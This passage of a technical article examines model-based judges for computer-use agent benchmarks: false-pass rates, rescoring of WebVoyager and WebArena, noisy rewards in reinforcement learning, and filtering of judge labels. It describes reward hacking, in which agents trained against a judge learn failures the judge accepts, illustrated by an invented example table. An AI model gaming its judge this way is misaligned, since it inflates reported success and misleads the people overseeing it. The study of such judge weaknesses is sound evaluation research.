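The GPT-5 agent stays ahead of Fara-7B throughout, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. On WebVoyager, the lead doubles under the new judge. The original judge passed most failures by either agent, which raised Fara-7B's score more because it failed much more often. On WebTailBench, the lead narrows under the new judge because the original passed about half of the GPT-5 agent's failures but only a quarter of Fara-7B's.

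On all three benchmarks, the original judge had a higher false-pass rate for the stronger agent. That fits the idea that better agents fail in less obvious ways. It also means that using one agent's error rates to correct another's score could give an inaccurate result.

In these figures, every disagreement counts as the original judge's mistake, but the Universal Verifier makes mistakes too. On 140 labelled WebTailBench runs by Fara-7B, the verifier marked 32% of the real successes as failures and 1% of the failures as successes. Correcting its WebTailBench scores with those rates gives about 33% for Fara-7B and 58% for the GPT-5 agent. The corrected gap is 25 points, slightly wider than under the original judge, so the verifier's strictness may explain the apparent narrowing. The original judge's scores are also closer to the corrected scores than the verifier's uncorrected scores are.

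This correction is rough because it assumes that the verifier errs equally often on both agents. For the GPT-5 agent on WebVoyager, the same error rates give a corrected success rate of 104%, which is impossible. Sampling error could explain the few points above 100%, but if the agent's true success rate were 80%, the verifier would have to recognise about 88% of its successes on WebVoyager, well above the 68% found for Fara-7B on WebTailBench.

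### Changes to the metric by the developers it scores

Microsoft had little to gain from halving its own agent's score on WebVoyager, but developers who change a benchmark's scoring and then report a record on it can benefit from the change.

Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) reported in *Surfer 2* that their agent of the same name, built at the company H, completed 69.6% of WebArena's tasks, the best result at the time. They had used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges in place of the rules that compared answers with reference text. They had also corrected 71 of the 812 tasks. One correction changed the expected number of orders from 24 to 21, and others fixed the misspelling "canlled" or replaced "around" with "near".

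The new judges could be more lenient or stricter than the old rules, depending on the task. In 45 tasks, the rules required an exact match, so a model could accept an answer with a harmless difference in wording. In 176 others, the rules only required the answer to contain certain text, so a model could reject a wrong answer that included that text.

The 71 corrections raised the agent's score by 2.2 points, or about 18 tasks, from 67.4%. Andreux and colleagues give no score under the original text-matching rules, so the effect of the larger change away from those rules is unknown. They also estimate that model-based evaluation has an error rate of 5% to 10%, which makes a lead of a few points hard to interpret.

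Even a correct repair can make a comparison unfair. If a rival agent had counted the 21 orders correctly, it would have failed the old task, and its published score would still include that failure. Developers can avoid this by rescoring stored runs from several agents with the same judge, as Microsoft did.

On WebVoyager, Andreux and colleagues used 590 of the 643 tasks, sent all Google searches to Bing and replaced the single GPT-4V judge with three votes by GPT-4o. Their agent scored 97.1%, compared with a previous best of 93.9%. The three votes may all be too lenient in the same way, since a GPT-4o version of this judge passed about half of the runs that had actually failed in Microsoft's tests.

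The agent's design may also affect its false-pass rate. Surfer 2 includes a model that checks each answer and sends the agent back to work if it finds a fault. This checker has already accepted many of the failures that remain, so an outside model judge may pass a larger share of them than it would for an agent without a checker.

Andreux and colleagues were more conservative on OSWorld, where they kept the scripts. Their agent used the terminal to switch Chrome's interface to Korean, a task the benchmark lists as impossible. They left such results out of the success rate.

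### What a false pass teaches an agent

In reinforcement learning, a false pass distorts the score and also rewards the behaviour that produced it. GRPO, a common method, has the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

If all eight attempts in a group fail, an accurate pass-or-fail judge gives them equal scores and the agent learns nothing. If the judge instead has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing each failure, there is a 57% chance that it passes at least one of the eight, which teaches the agent to repeat a failed attempt. False passes can therefore be especially harmful on tasks the agent can't yet complete.

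Random judge errors mostly slow training down. If the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of behaviour, a real success still earns a higher reward on average than a failure, and no type of failure earns more than another.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, apply the correction formula to the reward itself. They replace the judge's verdict of 1 or 0 with

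corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (s − f)

With the earlier rates of 0.95 and 0.30, a pass would earn 1.08 and a fail −0.46. The average reward is then 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure. In June 2026, they trained the agent UI-TARS with a small judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, that saw only the final screenshot. They estimated its error rates on a separate set of labelled tasks and trained a separate agent for each operating system:

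| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The corrected reward did better on all three systems, by an average of 5.1 points. When one agent trained for all three, the average advantage was only 1.6 points.

It isn't clear why the correction helped. Within one operating system, it subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another constant, which doesn't change the order of runs by reward. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in expectation, this kind of change makes no difference to the family of training methods they use. The gains may come from the scale of the rewards, from the way the method discounts later rewards, or from chance.

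The correction also can't stop an agent from learning to fail in ways the judge accepts. In the following invented example, the judge passes 95% of successes, 10% of obvious failures and 90% of failures that resemble successes. Training makes the agent somewhat better, but it also makes more of its failures misleading:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 50% |
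| Share of failures that resemble successes | 20% | 60% |
| Judge's false-pass rate | 26% | 58% |
| Measured success rate | 53.6% | 76.5% |
| Judge's accuracy | 82.4% | 68.5% |
| Success rate corrected with the old error rates | 40% | 73% |

The judge's accuracy falls by 14 points even though the judge hasn't changed. The measured success rate rises by 23 points, although the real gain is 10 points, and a correction based on the old labels overstates the gain even more.

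### Training only on runs that judges agree about

One way to reduce false passes is to discard runs on which judges disagree. *OSReward* did this to build the training data for OS-Shepherd, a pair of open judge models released in July 2026. The researchers collected about 322,000 verdicts from strong model judges and varied the screenshots each judge saw. They kept only the runs with near-unanimous verdicts and no dissent from the strongest judges, which left about 70,000 runs.

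Keeping only the runs on which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 agreed would retain about 86% of the runs and reduce the share of wrong labels from about 10% to 3.5%. This is a rough estimate based on how much the two judges' errors overlap. If their errors were independent, the share of wrong labels would fall to about 1.3%.

The filter removes the ambiguous runs, which are the most useful ones for training a new judge. The new judge also learns any mistake that all the original judges share.

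Even so, the filtered labels made the new judge much less lenient than the model it started from:

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures caught | Hard subset: successes passed | Hard subset: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |

A second stage of training focused on about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that the new judge usually passed but sometimes caught when it judged them repeatedly. The original judges had to have labeled those runs as failures, so this stage couldn't correct failures that all the original judges had missed.

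OS-Shepherd-9B still marks 42% of the failures in the hard subset as successes. An agent trained against it could learn to produce more failures of that kind, and a test on recordings of other agents wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Agreement before and after training

*LiteGUI* (2026) trained an agent with a reward based partly on a model's rating of the agent's planning. The model's ratings agreed with human ratings 90% of the time (kappa 0.79), but the paper says this agreement doesn't rule out reward hacking, in which an agent learns to score well without doing the task better.

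A judge's agreement with human labels can drop when it is applied to a larger set of data, even when no agent is training against it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose developers adjusted it until it exactly matched human labels on 80% of a small subset. On the full set, it matched them on only 51.9%.

*SeekJudge* comes closest to measuring how agreement changes during training. It scored training runs on OSWorld tasks with both model judges and the benchmark's scripts. Over 75 training steps, the judges' pass rates rose 2.9, 4.2 and 25.0 points more than the scripts' pass rates in three comparisons. If the two pass rates were equal at the start, the 25-point gap would mean that the judge and the script disagreed on at least a quarter of the runs by the end. Some of the extra passes may be valid results that the scripts don't recognise, and only human labels from the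 start and end of training could show how many.

A model judge can still be a useful reward. *SeekJudge* trained two agents on tasks in Chrome, in the presentation program Impress and in the operating system itself, using either the scripts or one of three model judges as the reward. It then used the scripts to measure success on separate test tasks:

| Reward during training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
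|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |

SeekJudge's average lead over the scripts was 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15. The other two judges did clearly worse than the scripts with Qwen3-VL-8B. Agents trained with the scripts had the highest success on the training tasks, so part of what they learned didn't carry over to new tasks. Each of the three areas had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so the results may not hold for a broader set.

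*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two defences against judge errors. ZeroGUI queries its judge several times and passes a run only if all the verdicts agree. If the errors were independent, three queries would reduce a false-pass rate of 30% to 2.7%, but would also reduce a success recall of 95% to 86%. A failed run that the judge gets wrong every time would still pass. WebRL trains its reward model on the agent's own recent runs to keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour. This can help only if the new runs are labelled reliably. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable during long training is still an open problem.

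A judge that takes no part in training can help detect reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such a judge to evaluate models that answer questions about images. The study measured how often the judge labelled the trained model's answer as reward hacking when the training reward scored that answer above the earlier model's.

Developers of computer-use agents could also have a script, a different model or a person recheck the tasks that the training judge marked as failed before training and passed afterwards. If many of the new passes are rejected, the rise in reward overstates the agent's improvement.
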